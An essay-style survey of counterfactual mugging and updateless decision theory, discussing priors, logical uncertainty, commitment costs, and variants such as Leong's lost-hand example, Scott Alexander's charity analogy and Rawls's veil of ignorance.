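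The method works only under a condition Kosoy calls pseudocausality. Roughly, what happens to you must not depend on what you would do in a situation that has no chance of arising. Omega's game meets the condition because the coin has an even chance of landing tails, which tests the prediction. The transparent version of Newcomb's problem doesn't meet it if the predictor responds to what you would do on seeing a full box. If she expects you to take both boxes, she leaves the second box empty, so you never see it full and can't prove her wrong. Adding a little noise, so that the box is sometimes full anyway, restores the condition.

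Recent work has made these claims more exact. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a series of LessWrong posts, models an agent that repeatedly faces counterfactual mugging and several similar problems. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* states a theorem that gives a sufficient condition for an infra-Bayesian agent to come close to the best decision, and the series identifies that condition as pseudocausality. The theorem links the best policy in the agent's model to the best policy in the actual problem, and assumes that policies are ranked by their value across both outcomes of the toss.

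A theorem about what such an agent would do also doesn't provide a practical method for building one. Kosoy has described infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning as something to aim for rather than a concrete algorithm, though she pointed to algorithms for simpler settings. Researchers have since begun to compare working agents. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports the result stated in its title, and uses Newcomb's problem as an example where CDT and EDT both misrepresent the environment. But success in repeated Newcomb problems would be little evidence of how an agent would respond to Omega's request, since ordinary learners already take one box.

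### Is every game a repeated game?

*In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (2018) sets out Demski's view that, in a sense, nobody ever faces a problem only once. On this view, lessons from repeated games can apply even to a person who is asked once.

Suppose you are playing chess and thinking of moving your bishop. You play out the game in your head, find that you would lose, and make a different move. Your move depends on the losing game even though you never played it. Demski describes the imagined game as earlier in "logical time", which orders results by which depend on which others rather than by when things happen. An agent facing a hard problem can similarly use smaller versions of it, or the same problem faced by agents with less time to think, as earlier rounds. An agent in a single prisoner's dilemma could even play tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move,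 by treating the examples it has reasoned through as the previous rounds.

In a comment under the post, the LessWrong user dranorter described the case that had originally prompted the term. You are in the desert as Parfit's hitchhiker, and the driver has noticed that you are lying about paying. You ask for a second chance, but repeating your promise isn't enough, because you are the same person who lied a moment ago. You have to convince the driver that you have thought it through since then. In one imagined past, you got a lift and didn't pay, the driver learned from it, and the next version of you died in the desert. If you can show that you have learned from these failures, even though they never happened, and that you won't change your mind on the way to the city, you may get your lift.

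Demski relied on this idea in his exchange with Leong, using the example of a logical inductor, a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it reasons. A new inductor given plenty of time to think about one problem spends that time on many others, because that is how it learns to reason. In effect, it simulates many versions of itself that have played similar games, though it doesn't play the game repeatedly itself.

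Demski found it plausible that a learning agent handles a new problem by generalising from similar earlier ones. He thought someone would have to explain why an agent that learned about its situation from repeated games should reason differently from one that learned about it indirectly. Leong agreed that repeated problems help us understand learning, but he cared whether the agent had the information the problem required, not how it had acquired it. Demski didn't see how this addressed his argument. Leong replied that the need to understand learning doesn't turn every problem into a repeated one. He said you could study a few repeated games first and then consider the single game as it stands.

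Leong could explain the difference by pointing out that a person who pays in every game of a long series collects $10,000 about half the time, while a person who pays once, on tails, collects nothing. But Demski's question still has some force, because even in a series with a predicting Omega, each payment on tails is a pure loss to the person who makes it, and the earlier and later wins don't depend on that payment. If it makes sense to pay on the 500th tails because paying is a good general policy, a supporter of paying can ask why the same policy is no good when there is only one tails. Gauthier would answer that a policy has to benefit the person who follows it. Parfit would deny that past benefits are enough to justify even the 500th payment.

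Demski warned readers not to take logical time too seriously. He meant it as an informal aid to intuition and wasn't interested in formalizing it. He also pointed out that repetition makes some problems harder. By the folk theorem, almost any outcome is possible when players meet repeatedly, including nearly constant defection in the prisoner's dilemma. This is less of a worry with Omega, who follows a fixed rule and isn't trying to win anything.

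A more serious difficulty is choosing which imagined games to learn from. Suppose you have just lost the toss and you picture 1,000 smaller versions of Omega's game, with a stake of $1 and a prize of $100. If you include the games that landed heads, paying earns an average of $49.50 a game, so you conclude that you should pay. If you include only games that landed tails, like yours, paying just loses $1. The games in both sets are similar to yours, but an updateless agent will learn from the first set and an updateful agent from the second. Thinking through more examples will therefore tend to confirm whichever view the agent started with.

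## Which requests may be refused because of what was already known?

An updateless agent does not pay every time Omega asks. It pays when the policy of paying has a positive expected value under its prior, so its answer depends on how likely that prior makes tails. If the prior gives tails a probability of *t*, the policy of paying in Nesov's game is worth:

(1 − *t*) × $10,000 − *t* × $100 = $10,000 − $10,100*t*

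For a fair coin, the expected gain from a policy of paying is $4,950, and it stays positive until *t*, the prior probability of tails, reaches 100/101, or about 99%. If the agent's prior already includes the fact that the coin landed tails, *t* is 1 and paying just loses $100. UDT then recommends refusing, as CDT and EDT do.

Demski gave Leong an example in which Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin. Everyone knows that the first digit is 3, so if that digit leads Omega to ask for money, you knew all along that it would ask, and Demski thought it sensible to refuse. For the fifth digit, he would not call either answer right or wrong. He accepted that how much information to put into the prior is subjective, even for a follower of UDT.

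He also described where such a prior might come from. When an agent that follows CDT rewrites itself to be updateless, its knowledge at that moment determines which requests it will later refuse. Similarly, a designer would build an updateless agent that refuses to pay on a particular toss only if the designer already knew the result and saw no reason to ignore it. Demski thought the prior's origin was more complicated for creatures that evolved.

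This explains why an agent has the prior it has, but not why it should keep using it. Suppose two people have the same values and know the same things today. One became updateless on Monday, before Omega's toss, and the other on Wednesday, after hearing that the coin landed tails. If Omega asks them both for $100 on Thursday, the first pays and the second refuses, only because they became updateless on different days. Someone who first thinks about the question after seeing tails is like the second person. She could be updateless from then on and still keep her $100, unless she has some reason to use an earlier prior than her current one.

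### Evidence that Omega also takes as given

The choice of prior looks less arbitrary when you consider how Omega makes its prediction. Demski and colleagues describe a game in which you pay $10 on tails and may receive $100 on heads. The coin is biased, with every degree of bias equally likely, and Omega lets you watch some practice tosses before the one that counts.

In one version, if the final toss lands heads, Omega predicts what you would have done on tails after seeing the same practice tosses, so you should take those tosses into account. Paying is worthwhile if the probability of tails is below 10/11, where the expected gain of $100 × 1/11 equals the expected loss of $10 × 10/11. If all *n* practice tosses land tails, the probability that the next one will too is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After nine tails this is exactly 10/11. After ten it is 11/12, so you should refuse, because paying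 would lose you 83 cents on average.

In the other version, Omega adds up the probability that you would pay across all the practice tosses you might have seen, and gives you the $100 on heads with that total probability. Being willing to pay after ten tails now helps you even when you see something else. Ten tails in a row had a probability of 1/11, so your willingness raises your chance of a reward by 1/11 whenever the final toss lands heads. The expected gain and cost, judged before any tosses, are:

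Gain: 0.5 × 1/11 × $100 = $4.55

Cost: 1/12 × $10 = $0.83

You should therefore pay even after ten tails. Demski and colleagues conclude that the evidence makes no difference in this version, and that you should treat the coin as fair.

*Doubts about Updatelessness*, a post based on a discussion with Demski, has a simpler example. You pay $1 on tails, and on heads you get $2 if you would have paid. Before the toss, you may look at a clue, which is equally likely to point to heads or tails and is right 75% of the time. If you always pay, you average 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50. If you look at the clue and are willing to pay only when it points to heads, you average:

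0.5 × (0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1) = $0.625

This works only if the clue stays the same when Omega works out what you would have done on tails. If Omega instead imagines that the clue also points to tails, you would refuse, so you never get the $2. You still pay $1 whenever the clue points to heads and the coin lands tails, which happens one time in eight.

| Policy | Omega keeps the clue you saw | Omega imagines a clue pointing to tails |
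| --- | --- | --- |
| Always pay | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Pay only if the clue points to heads | $0.625 | −$0.125 |

The post generalises the first column. Let *x* be information that Omega holds fixed, and let π be a policy for everything else. Then:

average over *x* of [max over π of E(*u* | π, *x*)] ≥ max over π of [average over *x* of E(*u* | π, *x*)]

On the left, you choose the best policy after seeing *x*, while on the right you choose one policy for every *x*. Choosing after seeing *x* can't be worse on average, since you could still choose the same policy for every *x*. This is the standard proof that information is never harmful, with policies in place of acts. So an updateless person would pay up to 12.5 cents to see the clue, whereas a follower of EDT would pay not to hear the result of Omega's toss.

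A good commitment to pay should therefore allow for any information that the predictor also takes as given. If you learn that Omega's coin had a 99.5% chance of landing tails, and Omega predicts what you would do knowing that, you may refuse, because 99.5% is above 100/101. But you may not use the fact that the coin landed tails as a reason to refuse. When the coin lands heads, Omega predicts what you would do on tails, so it does not take the actual result as given.

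Demski and colleagues use the same idea to explain why UDT usually gives ordinary advice. They divide the expected value of a response φ according to what the agent might observe:

E(*u* | φ) = Σ *p*(*o* | φ) × E(*u* | φ, *o*)

Here *o* stands for each possible observation. Taking an umbrella when you see rain doesn't change how likely rain was or what happens to you on dry days, so only the rainy case matters to the choice, and you can treat the rain as given. In counterfactual mugging, your response to tails changes what Omega gives you on heads, so you can't treat tails as given.

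This gives an updateless agent a principled way to decide what to update on. But it would not persuade Leong's person to become updateless, because it ranks policies by their value before the toss, and she doubts that this value still matters.

### A predictor who rewards refusers

Whether to commit to paying Omega also depends on the prior probability of meeting No-mega, a rival predictor who rewards people who would have refused Omega. In the comments under *Counterfactual Mugging*, the person who invented No-mega imagined a magic box marked with *p*, the probability that No-mega, rather than Omega, will come out. With Nesov's stakes, you should commit to paying only if *p* is below about 33%. Another commenter used a reward only ten times the price. If the price is $10 and the reward is $100, paying is worth (1 − *p*) × $45 and refusing is worth *p* × $100, so the limit is 9/29, or about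 31%. The limit never exceeds one third, however low the price.

Suppose the box was marked 50%, and Omega comes out. You then know you won't meet No-mega. But No-mega would have based its reward on what you would do if Omega asked, without taking Omega's arrival as given. An updateless agent therefore still counts No-mega's reward and refuses Omega, even if the coin was fair. It refuses because of a reward it knows it can't get, and it pays in Nesov's original game for the same reason.

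No real box tells you the value of *p*. One answer in *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?* is that people normally stipulate the prior in these cases. With a realistic, broad prior, you would pay because predictors like Omega are more likely to exist than predictors like No-mega. Paying then depends on a guess about which kind of predictor is more likely. A commenter in the 2009 thread thought these possibilities mostly cancel out, since a predictor who does the reverse of No-mega is about as likely as No-mega.

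Demski is less confident that they cancel. He returned to the choice of prior in an essay published online as both *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* and *In defense of open-minded UDT*. In it he imagines Lizard World, whose inhabitants value updateful behaviour for its own sake and richly reward anyone whose policy is updateful. If your prior gave you a 50% chance of ending up there, you would refuse Omega on Earth to get the lizards' reward.

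The probability need not be that high. If you gave Lizard World a 1% chance and the lizards paid $1,000,000 for refusing, refusing would have an expected value of $10,000, compared with $4,900.50 for paying. Demski worries that an agent needs a broad prior in order to learn, and that a broad prior gives some weight to many worlds like this. Unlike an updateful agent, an updateless one can't ignore these worlds once it knows it is on Earth.

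One commenter replied that there would have to be more worlds that reward refusing than punish it. Demski conceded that he had overstated the problem, but still expected imaginary worlds to sway an agent with a broad prior in many situations, unless someone had designed the prior to prevent this. Another commenter pointed out that an ordinary Bayesian might give up apples in case a god rewards this after death. Demski agreed, but thought that UDT has both this problem and the lizard problem, and that the lizard problem is harder to deal with.

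### How long should the old prior last?

The essay begins with a version of Omega's game that tests how long you would keep acting on your prior. Omega asks for $100, and you pay. A week later it asks again, based on the same coin toss, and it plans to ask every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000 for every week in which you would have paid.

A follower of UDT never stops paying, because each week's payment is as good a deal under the prior as the first. Demski suspects that many people would feel foolish by the hundredth week, but one of his readers compared the arrangement to a single game with a recurring payment, and another was happy to pay for 50 years. Fifty years of weekly payments would cost $260,000, compared with the $26 million the follower would have received if the coin had landed heads.

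Demski considers a rule called Eventual Learning, under which an agent follows UDT using a prior that includes everything it observed up to some earlier time, and that earlier time keeps moving forward. If every request depends on the same coin, the agent might pay for years, but it eventually stops because its prior comes to include the fact that the coin landed tails. Demski still wants an agent to learn to pay when each request has its own coin, so in that case it might refuse only a finite number of times.

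Like Demski's earlier remark about finite refusals, Eventual Learning doesn't settle what to do about a single request, because it sets no deadline for updating on a particular fact. An agent that updated immediately on everything would also satisfy it. Demski admits in a footnote that a closely related rule has the same loophole, and says he has something slower in mind. He doesn't firmly endorse Eventual Learning, and offers it mainly to show that UDT can refuse to learn in ways that seem bad.

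Demski also considers the idea that the different possible outcomes bargain over what the agent will do. The tails side might agree to give up $100 once for the sake of $10,000 on heads, but not every week forever. However, he notes that the heads side has nothing to offer in return for a single payment, so the bargain would have to be part of some larger exchange. He leaves the details as an open problem.

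An imagined critic in the essay insists that an agent has no choice but to trust its own prior. Demski answers that people don't know exactly what their priors are and are still working out which one they endorse. If you had narrowed the human prior down to two candidates, and one of them would lead to disaster, you would want an AI to find out which was right before acting on either. He concludes that some priors are more correct than others, but that correctness involves more than accuracy. An accurate prior would already include the result of each coin flip, and an agent that used it would never pay Omega.

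In a footnote, he points out that the usual discussion of counterfactual mugging involves an unstated step. You learn from the story that the coin landed tails, so to apply UDT, somebody has to construct a prior in which heads and tails were equally likely. The person in Nesov's story never held that prior.

In the comments, one reader doubted that priors are purely subjective and thought philosophers might discover what they should contain. A second reader, who had helped to formulate open-minded updatelessness, said the original idea was to revise your prior when you reflect on how to set it or become aware of a possibility you had never considered. Someone surprised by Omega's game has become aware of such a possibility. She should pay if she adds a fair toss to her old prior, and refuse if she adds a toss that landed tails. Adding a fair toss seems more natural because she believes the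 coin was fair, but she could believe that and still think the known result should decide what she does.

### When the coin is a mathematical fact

*Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009) replaces Omega's coin with the 10,000th digit of pi. Omega asks for $100 if the digit is even, and if it is odd, rewards people who would have paid had it been even. If you have never calculated that digit, you might give each possibility a probability of one half, so paying would again seem worth $4,950.

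You could find out the 10,000th digit of pi just by thinking for long enough. For an agent that calculates quickly, it is as obvious as the first digit is to you. Unlike a coin toss, a digit of pi gives you no natural moment to return to when nobody could have known the result, so how far back you have to go depends on how well you can calculate.

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) gives an argument for paying anyway. An AI has to write a program that will face Omega's request, with the millionth digit of pi as the coin. The AI can't calculate the digit, but the program will be able to. Making the program pay is equivalent to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even, so the AI writes a program that pays. The program will hand over the $100 even if the digit is as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. If the program refused, the AI that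 designed it would wish it had been different.

*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) proposes that an agent should inherit a "logical prior" from designers who couldn't do the calculation. The agent would pay Omega based on that prior, but if someone offered it a straightforward bet on the same digit, it would do the calculation and use the answer. This fits the lesson of the practice tosses, because an ordinary bookmaker doesn't reward you for what you would do if the digit were different. Under this proposal, which requests the agent refuses depends on how much its designers knew.

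Some people doubt that the question makes sense. A commenter under *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* considered someone who checks the digit before paying. If the digit is odd, Omega has to work out what she would have done after checking and finding it even. But if she had checked properly, she would have found that it was odd. Omega could work out what she would do if she mistakenly found it even, but that isn't the same as what she would do if it were even.

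*Doubts about Updatelessness* develops this difficulty. Imagining a different digit means changing all the mathematics that depends on it, and there is no obvious place to stop. Suppose Omega changes only the most obvious calculations in its model of each agent. Suppose also that two agents would behave in the same way, but one works out the digit by an obscure method that Omega fails to alter. In Omega's model, that agent still knows the true digit, realises that the situation is unreal, and agrees to pay. The other agent believes the false digit and refuses. Omega would then reward only the first agent, because of how that agent works out the digit. This makes the game unfair in much the same way as one that rewards agents for running on a particular processor.

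Demski and colleagues see another problem with relying on an early prior, because an agent that is still learning to reason starts with almost arbitrary beliefs about mathematics. They call this prior "terrible", and the commitments the agent would have made at the start are a poor guide to what it should do later. They would like the agent to act as though it had updated on its later reasoning whenever that helps, but they have not yet worked out how to define this for mathematical beliefs.

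### What does committing early cost?

Promising to pay before you learn more sometimes costs little. In the practice-toss game, you expect to gain $45 if you promise at the outset, and about $45.45 if you can first learn the coin's exact bias and Omega takes that bias as given. In the game with the clue, promising to pay without looking costs you 12.5 cents out of a possible 62.5.

Martín Soto argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) that the loss can be much greater when agents deal with each other. He uses the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each chooses whether to swerve. Suppose a driver who goes straight gains 1 if the other swerves, and the one who swerves loses 1. If both go straight, each loses 10, and if both swerve, neither gains or loses. A driver who is 95% sure that the other will swerve expects 0.45 from going straight and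 −0.05 from swerving, so she commits to going straight. If the other driver reasons the same way, they crash and each loses 10.

A driver who waits to see what the other driver does can avoid a crash, but if he knows she will wait, he can go straight and force her to swerve. Soto thinks every agent faces this trade-off. Letting your action depend on information helps you respond well to the situation, but it can also let others exploit you. Likewise, learning a digit of pi may be useful for many purposes, but if you let it affect your answer to Omega, you lose the reward you would have got if the digit had been favourable.

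Yudkowsky objected in the comments that updateless agents never need to avoid information, because they can learn anything and then respond as their earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but replied that the earlier self has to decide, before it knows much, which information may affect which actions. No rule makes that decision correctly for every set of beliefs an agent might have, and agents with different priors may make conflicting commitments.

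Another commenter suggested updating on calculations but not on observations. An agent following this rule would pay when Omega tosses a coin and refuse when Omega uses a digit of pi that the agent has worked out. The agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking. The commenter accepted that the agent would lose money if Omega often used digits. Soto answered that philosophers have long doubted whether anyone can draw a sharp line between calculations and observations, and that other agents might not follow the rule. Two days after his original post, Soto published *The lattice of partial updatelessness*, which discusses the many positions between updating on everything and updating on nothing.

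These drawbacks hardly arise in Nesov's game. Omega follows a fixed rule and isn't competing with you, and Nesov's description specifies the odds and the stakes. Someone who commits to paying in exactly that situation gives up no useful information. Leong suggests committing in advance to pay in any such situation, which is riskier because you may not yet know the odds, the stakes or what the predictor will hold fixed. It would be safer to commit to paying only if the deal would have been worthwhile based on everything that you and the predictor both take as given.

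## What does the example of losing a hand to save a life show?

It is easy to commit to giving up $100. Leong told Demski that he wanted to understand undiluted versions of the problem, so he replaced the $100 with a hand. In his version, Omega tosses a coin, it lands tails, and Omega asks to cut off your hand. Had the coin landed heads, your life would have been in danger, and Omega would have saved you if it predicted that you would give up the hand on tails. Leong thought you would find it "awfully tempting" to keep your hand, and asked why a commitment you would have made, but never did, should matter.

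The example fits his earlier remark that Demski's argument might persuade someone to part with $100 but not to let themselves be tortured.

### Is the hand a good bargain before the toss?

Leong gave no figures, so these are illustrative. Suppose dying counts as −100, losing a hand as −30, and going home unharmed as 0.

| | Tails | Heads | Value before the toss | Value after tails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
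| Give the hand when asked | −30 | 0 | −15 | −30 |
| Keep the hand | 0 | −100 | −50 | 0 |

Before the toss, the policy of giving the hand is better by:

0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 30 = 35

With a fair coin, giving up the hand is the better policy for anyone who would rather lose a hand than die. But if the coin lands tails, you lose a hand and gain nothing. The money case has the same structure, so if Demski's argument gives you a reason to pay $100, it also gives you a reason to give up the hand.

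The margin is much narrower here, though. Nesov's reward is 100 times the payment, while the life is worth only about three times the hand. If the coin were biased, a policy of paying Nesov's $100 would be worthwhile until the probability of tails reached about 99%, but a policy of giving up the hand would stop being worthwhile at 100/130, or about 77%.

The hand bargain is also a kind of insurance, whereas the money game is a gamble. Refusing the money game guarantees you $0, so a very cautious person might decline even before the toss. Refusing to give up your hand means risking death, so a cautious person has an extra reason to commit. But Omega collects the hand, which is the premium, only after the danger has passed, from people who never signed up and turned out not to need the cover, and probably few people would pay an ordinary insurer on those terms.

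### Why does the hand feel different?

Many people who would give Omega $100 would probably refuse to give up a hand. They may have noticed a good reason to refuse that they overlooked when only $100 was at stake, but the two cases differ in several ways besides the size of the loss.

The hand example has a lower ratio of gain to loss than the original problem, where Omega asks for $100 and offers $10,000. You can test whether this matters using money alone. Suppose Omega asks for $3,000 on tails and still offers $10,000 on heads. Before the toss, paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $3,000 = $3,500. If you would pay $100 but not $3,000, your reluctance about the hand isn't only horror at losing part of your body. You can also keep your life as the reward but replace the loss of the hand with a scratch that counts as −1, which restores the ratio of 100 to 1. Someone who would accept the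 scratch but not the loss of the hand is responding to the size of the loss. The calculation before the toss already includes that size, so it can't be the whole case against giving up the hand.

A small price also allows you to hedge. If you give the argument for paying a probability *c* of being right, and paying is worth $4,950 if it is right and wastes $100 if it is wrong, then paying is worthwhile when *c* is above about 2%. With the hand, you would gain 35 if the argument is right and lose 30 if it is wrong, so *c* has to be above 46%. If torture counted as −90 and would have saved your life on heads, the gain would be only 5, and you would need to be about 95% confident. These figures assume that you can measure what is at stake under both views on one scale, which is debatable. Still, they suggest one explanation of Leong's remark about torture, because the same argument, held with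 the same moderate confidence, could justify giving up $100 and nothing worse. The hand is also a better test than the money, because a person has to find the argument fairly convincing to give up a hand but may pay $100 as a hedge.

Doubt about Omega has a similar effect. Suppose that for every genuine Omega there are *n* impostors, who toss no coin and simply ask. For each genuine game, a policy of agreeing to every request is then worth:

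Money: $4,950 − $100*n*

Hand: 35 − 30*n*

The first policy is still worthwhile with 49 impostors for every Omega. The second is barely worthwhile with one impostor per Omega and is a bad policy with two. Nesov stipulates that Omega is honest and that you know it. But people have spent their lives learning not to trust strangers with knives, and may be unable to set that distrust aside. If so, part of their reluctance comes from a risk of deception that the story excludes.

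The loss is also more vivid, because you can see and feel the hand, while the death never happened. And losing a hand is permanent, whereas you can earn another $100. That permanence matters, but the figure of −30 is meant to cover all the years of living with one hand, so counting it separately would count it twice.

You can also make the other side of the bargain vivid. A commenter under *Counterfactual Mugging* suggested imagining that Omega apologises to you, explaining that it would have given you $10,000, but it simulated asking you for $100 and you refused. You would wish you had been someone who pays. In Leong's version, you would be dying while Omega explained that it could have saved you if you had been willing to lose a hand. This is a fair answer to anyone who refuses only because losing the hand seems more real than dying. It won't persuade someone who refuses because she knows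 the coin landed tails, since in the story it landed heads.

In the hand example, it is also easy to overlook the people harmed by the policy of keeping the hand, because they die. If 1,000 people would give the hand and 1,000 would keep it, and half of each group sees tails, 500 givers lose a hand and 500 keepers die. Anyone who judged the two policies by talking to survivors would conclude that keeping your hand is harmless, since every surviving keeper is unharmed. In the money game, the refusers who saw heads could still complain.

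These considerations show that the strong feeling Leong appeals to has several possible sources, and his doubt about hypothetical commitments is only one of them. That doubt applies equally to the $100, which Leong still leaned towards paying. None of this shows that keeping the hand would be a mistake.

### Would you lose a hand for a friend?

Demski answered with his own example, in which a friend would face serious danger to rescue you and counts on you to do the same. You can now save that friend from a fatal injury by sacrificing your hand. Demski called this "a good deal", since your life could have been the one at risk. He offered the example as an appeal to ordinary moral intuition, and said that his real justification was still the argument about thinking ahead.

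Leong replied that the example doesn't work for agents who are "counter-factually selfish", meaning they care nothing about the selves they might have been. Demski disagreed. He admitted that true altruism is hard to distinguish in human psychology from reciprocal altruism, which is helping people in return for their help. But he had called the sacrifice a good deal to appeal to reciprocity. He thought you could reasonably trade your hand for having your life saved in a situation that could have come about but didn't, even if you had never considered the trade beforehand. He felt that Leong kept denying this without explaining why the actual situation should have priority, and the two soon accused each other of circular reasoning.

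Saving the friend differs from granting Omega's request because the friend is real and will live if you give up your hand. You can justify the sacrifice by after-the-toss value alone. If your friend's death would count as −60 for you and losing a hand as −30, losing the hand is the better outcome, and you don't have to consider what might have happened to you instead.

Suppose someone else has already rescued your friend, so that reciprocity is the only reason left to cut off your hand. Your friend would still have risked great harm for you, and the life in danger could still have been yours. Almost nobody would cut off a hand for those reasons. Yet this case is much closer to Leong's, in which losing the hand helps no one.

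Demski could still say that reciprocity matters somewhat in itself. Suppose two people are in equal danger, you can save only one, and only the first would have risked her life for you. Many people would save the first, although she never actually did so. So help that someone would have given can apparently affect what you should do. But you could explain this preference by fairness or gratitude to a living person. When Omega asks for your hand, there is no such person to be fair to, and Omega loses nothing if you refuse.

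A LessWrong post, *Counterfactual mugging: alien abduction edition*, describes a case where your sacrifice still benefits someone, but not a friend. Omega kidnaps you and an alien whose values you know nothing about, then tosses a coin to decide which of you will choose what happens. You get the choice. You can lose an arm and you both go home, or you can go home unharmed and the alien dies. Omega wipes the memories of everyone who survives, so you can't be choosing for the sake of your reputation or a later favour.

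The post's author acknowledged that this was not really a counterfactual mugging. Commenters pointed out that in Omega's usual game, what you would do on tails determines what happens to you on heads, whereas here, if the coin had favoured the alien, your fate would have depended on the alien's decision. One commenter said the case would become a counterfactual mugging if Omega also told you that the alien would decide exactly as you do.

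Another commenter pointed out that the game is equivalent to a prisoner's dilemma for someone who judges strategies before the toss. The table uses the illustrative values to show your expected value before the toss, assuming that an arm counts the same as a hand and you care only about yourself.

| | The alien would give an arm | The alien would refuse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| You would give an arm | −15 | −65 |
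| You would refuse | 0 | −50 |

You do better by 15 if you would refuse, whatever the alien would do. But you each expect −50 if you would both refuse, and −15 if you would both give an arm. If the alien is certain to decide as you do, those are the only two possible outcomes, so giving an arm is better by 35, as in Leong's example.

So the selfish advantage before the toss comes from the link between the two decisions, and it would be just as large if the alien were only a possibility. After the toss, the alien's existence matters a great deal to anyone who isn't completely selfish, because you have lost an arm but saved a life. In Leong's example, you would have lost a hand without saving anyone.

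### Three other requests

The same features help clarify three more cases that people have compared with Omega's request. In the first, your friend Bob has bought you a losing lottery ticket and wants his $100 back. In the second, Omega wants you to commit fifteen murders. In the third, a poor person asks a rich one for charity.

| Request | Who benefits if you agree | Prior relationship | What it costs | Why trust the claim? |
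| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leong's hand | Nobody | None | Your hand | The story stipulates it |
| Demski's friend | The friend | Mutual trust | Your hand | You know your friend |
| Bob's ticket | Bob | Close friendship | $100 | Bob did buy a ticket |
| Fifteen murders | Nobody | None | Fifteen lives | You may be insane |
| Charity | The poor person | None | Some money | You have only their word |

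A commenter under *Counterfactual Mugging* was willing to repay Bob because the ticket had an even chance of winning $10,000, and so was worth $5,000 when Bob bought it. This is the same as the before-the-toss argument. Another commenter doubted that the outcomes were linked as they are in Omega's game, since Bob might have given you the prize even if you would not have repaid him for a losing ticket.

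The story doesn't specify whether Bob's help depended on your willingness to repay him. If he would have handed over the prize anyway, your willingness made no difference to your chance of winning. If he bought the ticket only because he trusted you to repay him, you had that chance because you were willing to pay, much as Parfit's hitchhiker gets her lift. In both versions, Bob is $100 poorer because he tried to do you a favour, and your payment makes up his loss. You can repay him for that reason alone and still refuse Omega, who has spent nothing on you.

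The example of the fifteen murders came up in the same thread, after a commenter said that of course they would give a trustworthy Omega $100. In the new version, if the coin had landed heads, Omega might have explained how to build a safe and beneficial artificial general intelligence. It landed tails, so Omega asks you to murder fifteen people. Someone answered that they would do it if Omega was trustworthy, but that trusting Omega with stakes this high was a big assumption.

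One reply was that raising the stakes like this doesn't work, because you are more likely to have gone insane than to have received such a request from Omega. It cited *Ethical Injunctions*, an essay by Yudkowsky about moral prohibitions you should keep even when you seem to have a good argument for breaking them. Others thought this was evasive. If an apparent meeting with Omega suggests insanity, it also does so when Omega asks for $100, and you can still ask what you should do if you are sane.

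Whether it is good to be someone who would commit the murders depends heavily on whether the request can be trusted. Suppose Omega's knowledge would save a million lives. Before the toss, this policy saves an expected 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 15, or about 500,000, lives per genuine game. Acting on a delusion kills 15 people and saves nobody. The policy therefore does more harm than good if such delusions are more than about 33,000 times as common as genuine games. Since nobody has met Omega and some people do have delusions that they must kill, the reply about insanity is a very good one in real life.

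In reply, a commenter proposed a world where everyone knows that Omega exists and has long kept promises of this kind, so believing the offer would not be a sign of madness. The commenter then felt much less uncomfortable, and concluded that some of what had seemed a purely ethical constraint was really a social one. If you were only worried about being deceived, the same change should make it easier to give up the hand. If you still want to keep it, you must have some other reason.

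Even in that world, our judgments about the murders are a poor guide to whether it is rational to give up the hand. The fifteen victims have agreed to nothing, and many people think that killing them would be wrong whatever you had promised. Someone could refuse to kill them for that reason and still think it rational to give up her own hand, because only she would bear the loss.

### Charity and the veil of ignorance

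The blogger Scott Alexander used counterfactual mugging to explain something closer to ordinary morality, in a passage quoted in *“Counterfactual mugging” a.k.a. “charity”* (2018). In his version, God asks you for $5 after a coin toss and would have given you $1,000,000 if the coin had landed the other way. Alexander then imagines a poor person speaking to a rich one. Before God decided which of them would be rich, the poor person had resolved that, if rich, they would give charity to the other if and only if they predicted that the other would do the same. Having ended up poor, they now ask the rich person for money anyway.

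Alexander thought that people who would pay God might agree to this too, if they ignored some complications. The poor person probably can't predict what the rich one would have done, and may not have made any such resolution before learning who was poor. He thought the argument led most of the way to the veil of ignorance, which the philosopher John Rawls made famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own position in it.

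An updateless agent and a person behind Rawls's veil of ignorance both set aside something they could know about their own luck, but for different reasons. Rawls excludes this knowledge because he thinks it would be unfair for people to tailor the principles to their own advantage. The updateless agent ignores the coin's result because ignoring it has a higher expected value for her before the toss. A rich person who cares about fairness has a reason to give to a poor person, who is real and needs the money, but fairness gives you no similar reason to let Omega take your hand.

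What you would have agreed to also depends on how you would have treated risk. Rawls thought that people behind the veil would make the worst position as good as possible. Someone who followed that rule before Omega's toss would refuse to commit to paying the $100, since she could lose $100 by agreeing and nothing by refusing. She would agree to give up the hand, since the worst result would then be losing a hand instead of dying. So anyone who tells you to act as you would have committed to act must first say which rule for handling risk you would have used.

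The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a more basic objection in his 1973 essay on Rawls, *The Original Position*. He argued that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, not even a weak one. Suppose you would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, when you did not know what it was worth. On Tuesday you discover it is valuable. Dworkin thought nobody could fairly make you sell it for $100 on Wednesday on the grounds that you would have agreed on Monday.

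The seller and the person who has lost Omega's toss would each have accepted a bargain before learning something that made it a bad one, but neither actually accepted it. Leong's question about the hand is much like Dworkin's about the painting. A supporter of paying can point out that the seller would have agreed only because she didn't know the painting's value, whereas you would have agreed to Omega's terms knowing the exact odds and stakes. That makes Omega's bargain a better one to have accepted, but it doesn't mean that you accepted it.

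Dworkin thought hypothetical agreements had some use. In another of his examples, poker players discover in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short. One player wants to abandon the hand, but another, who is winning, refuses. The first can say that they would all have agreed to abandon it if someone had raised the matter before the game. According to Dworkin, this draws attention to the reason for abandoning the hand, which is that doing so is obviously fair and that only someone who stood to lose by it would object. He didn't think the imagined agreement itself bound the winning player, who had never made it.

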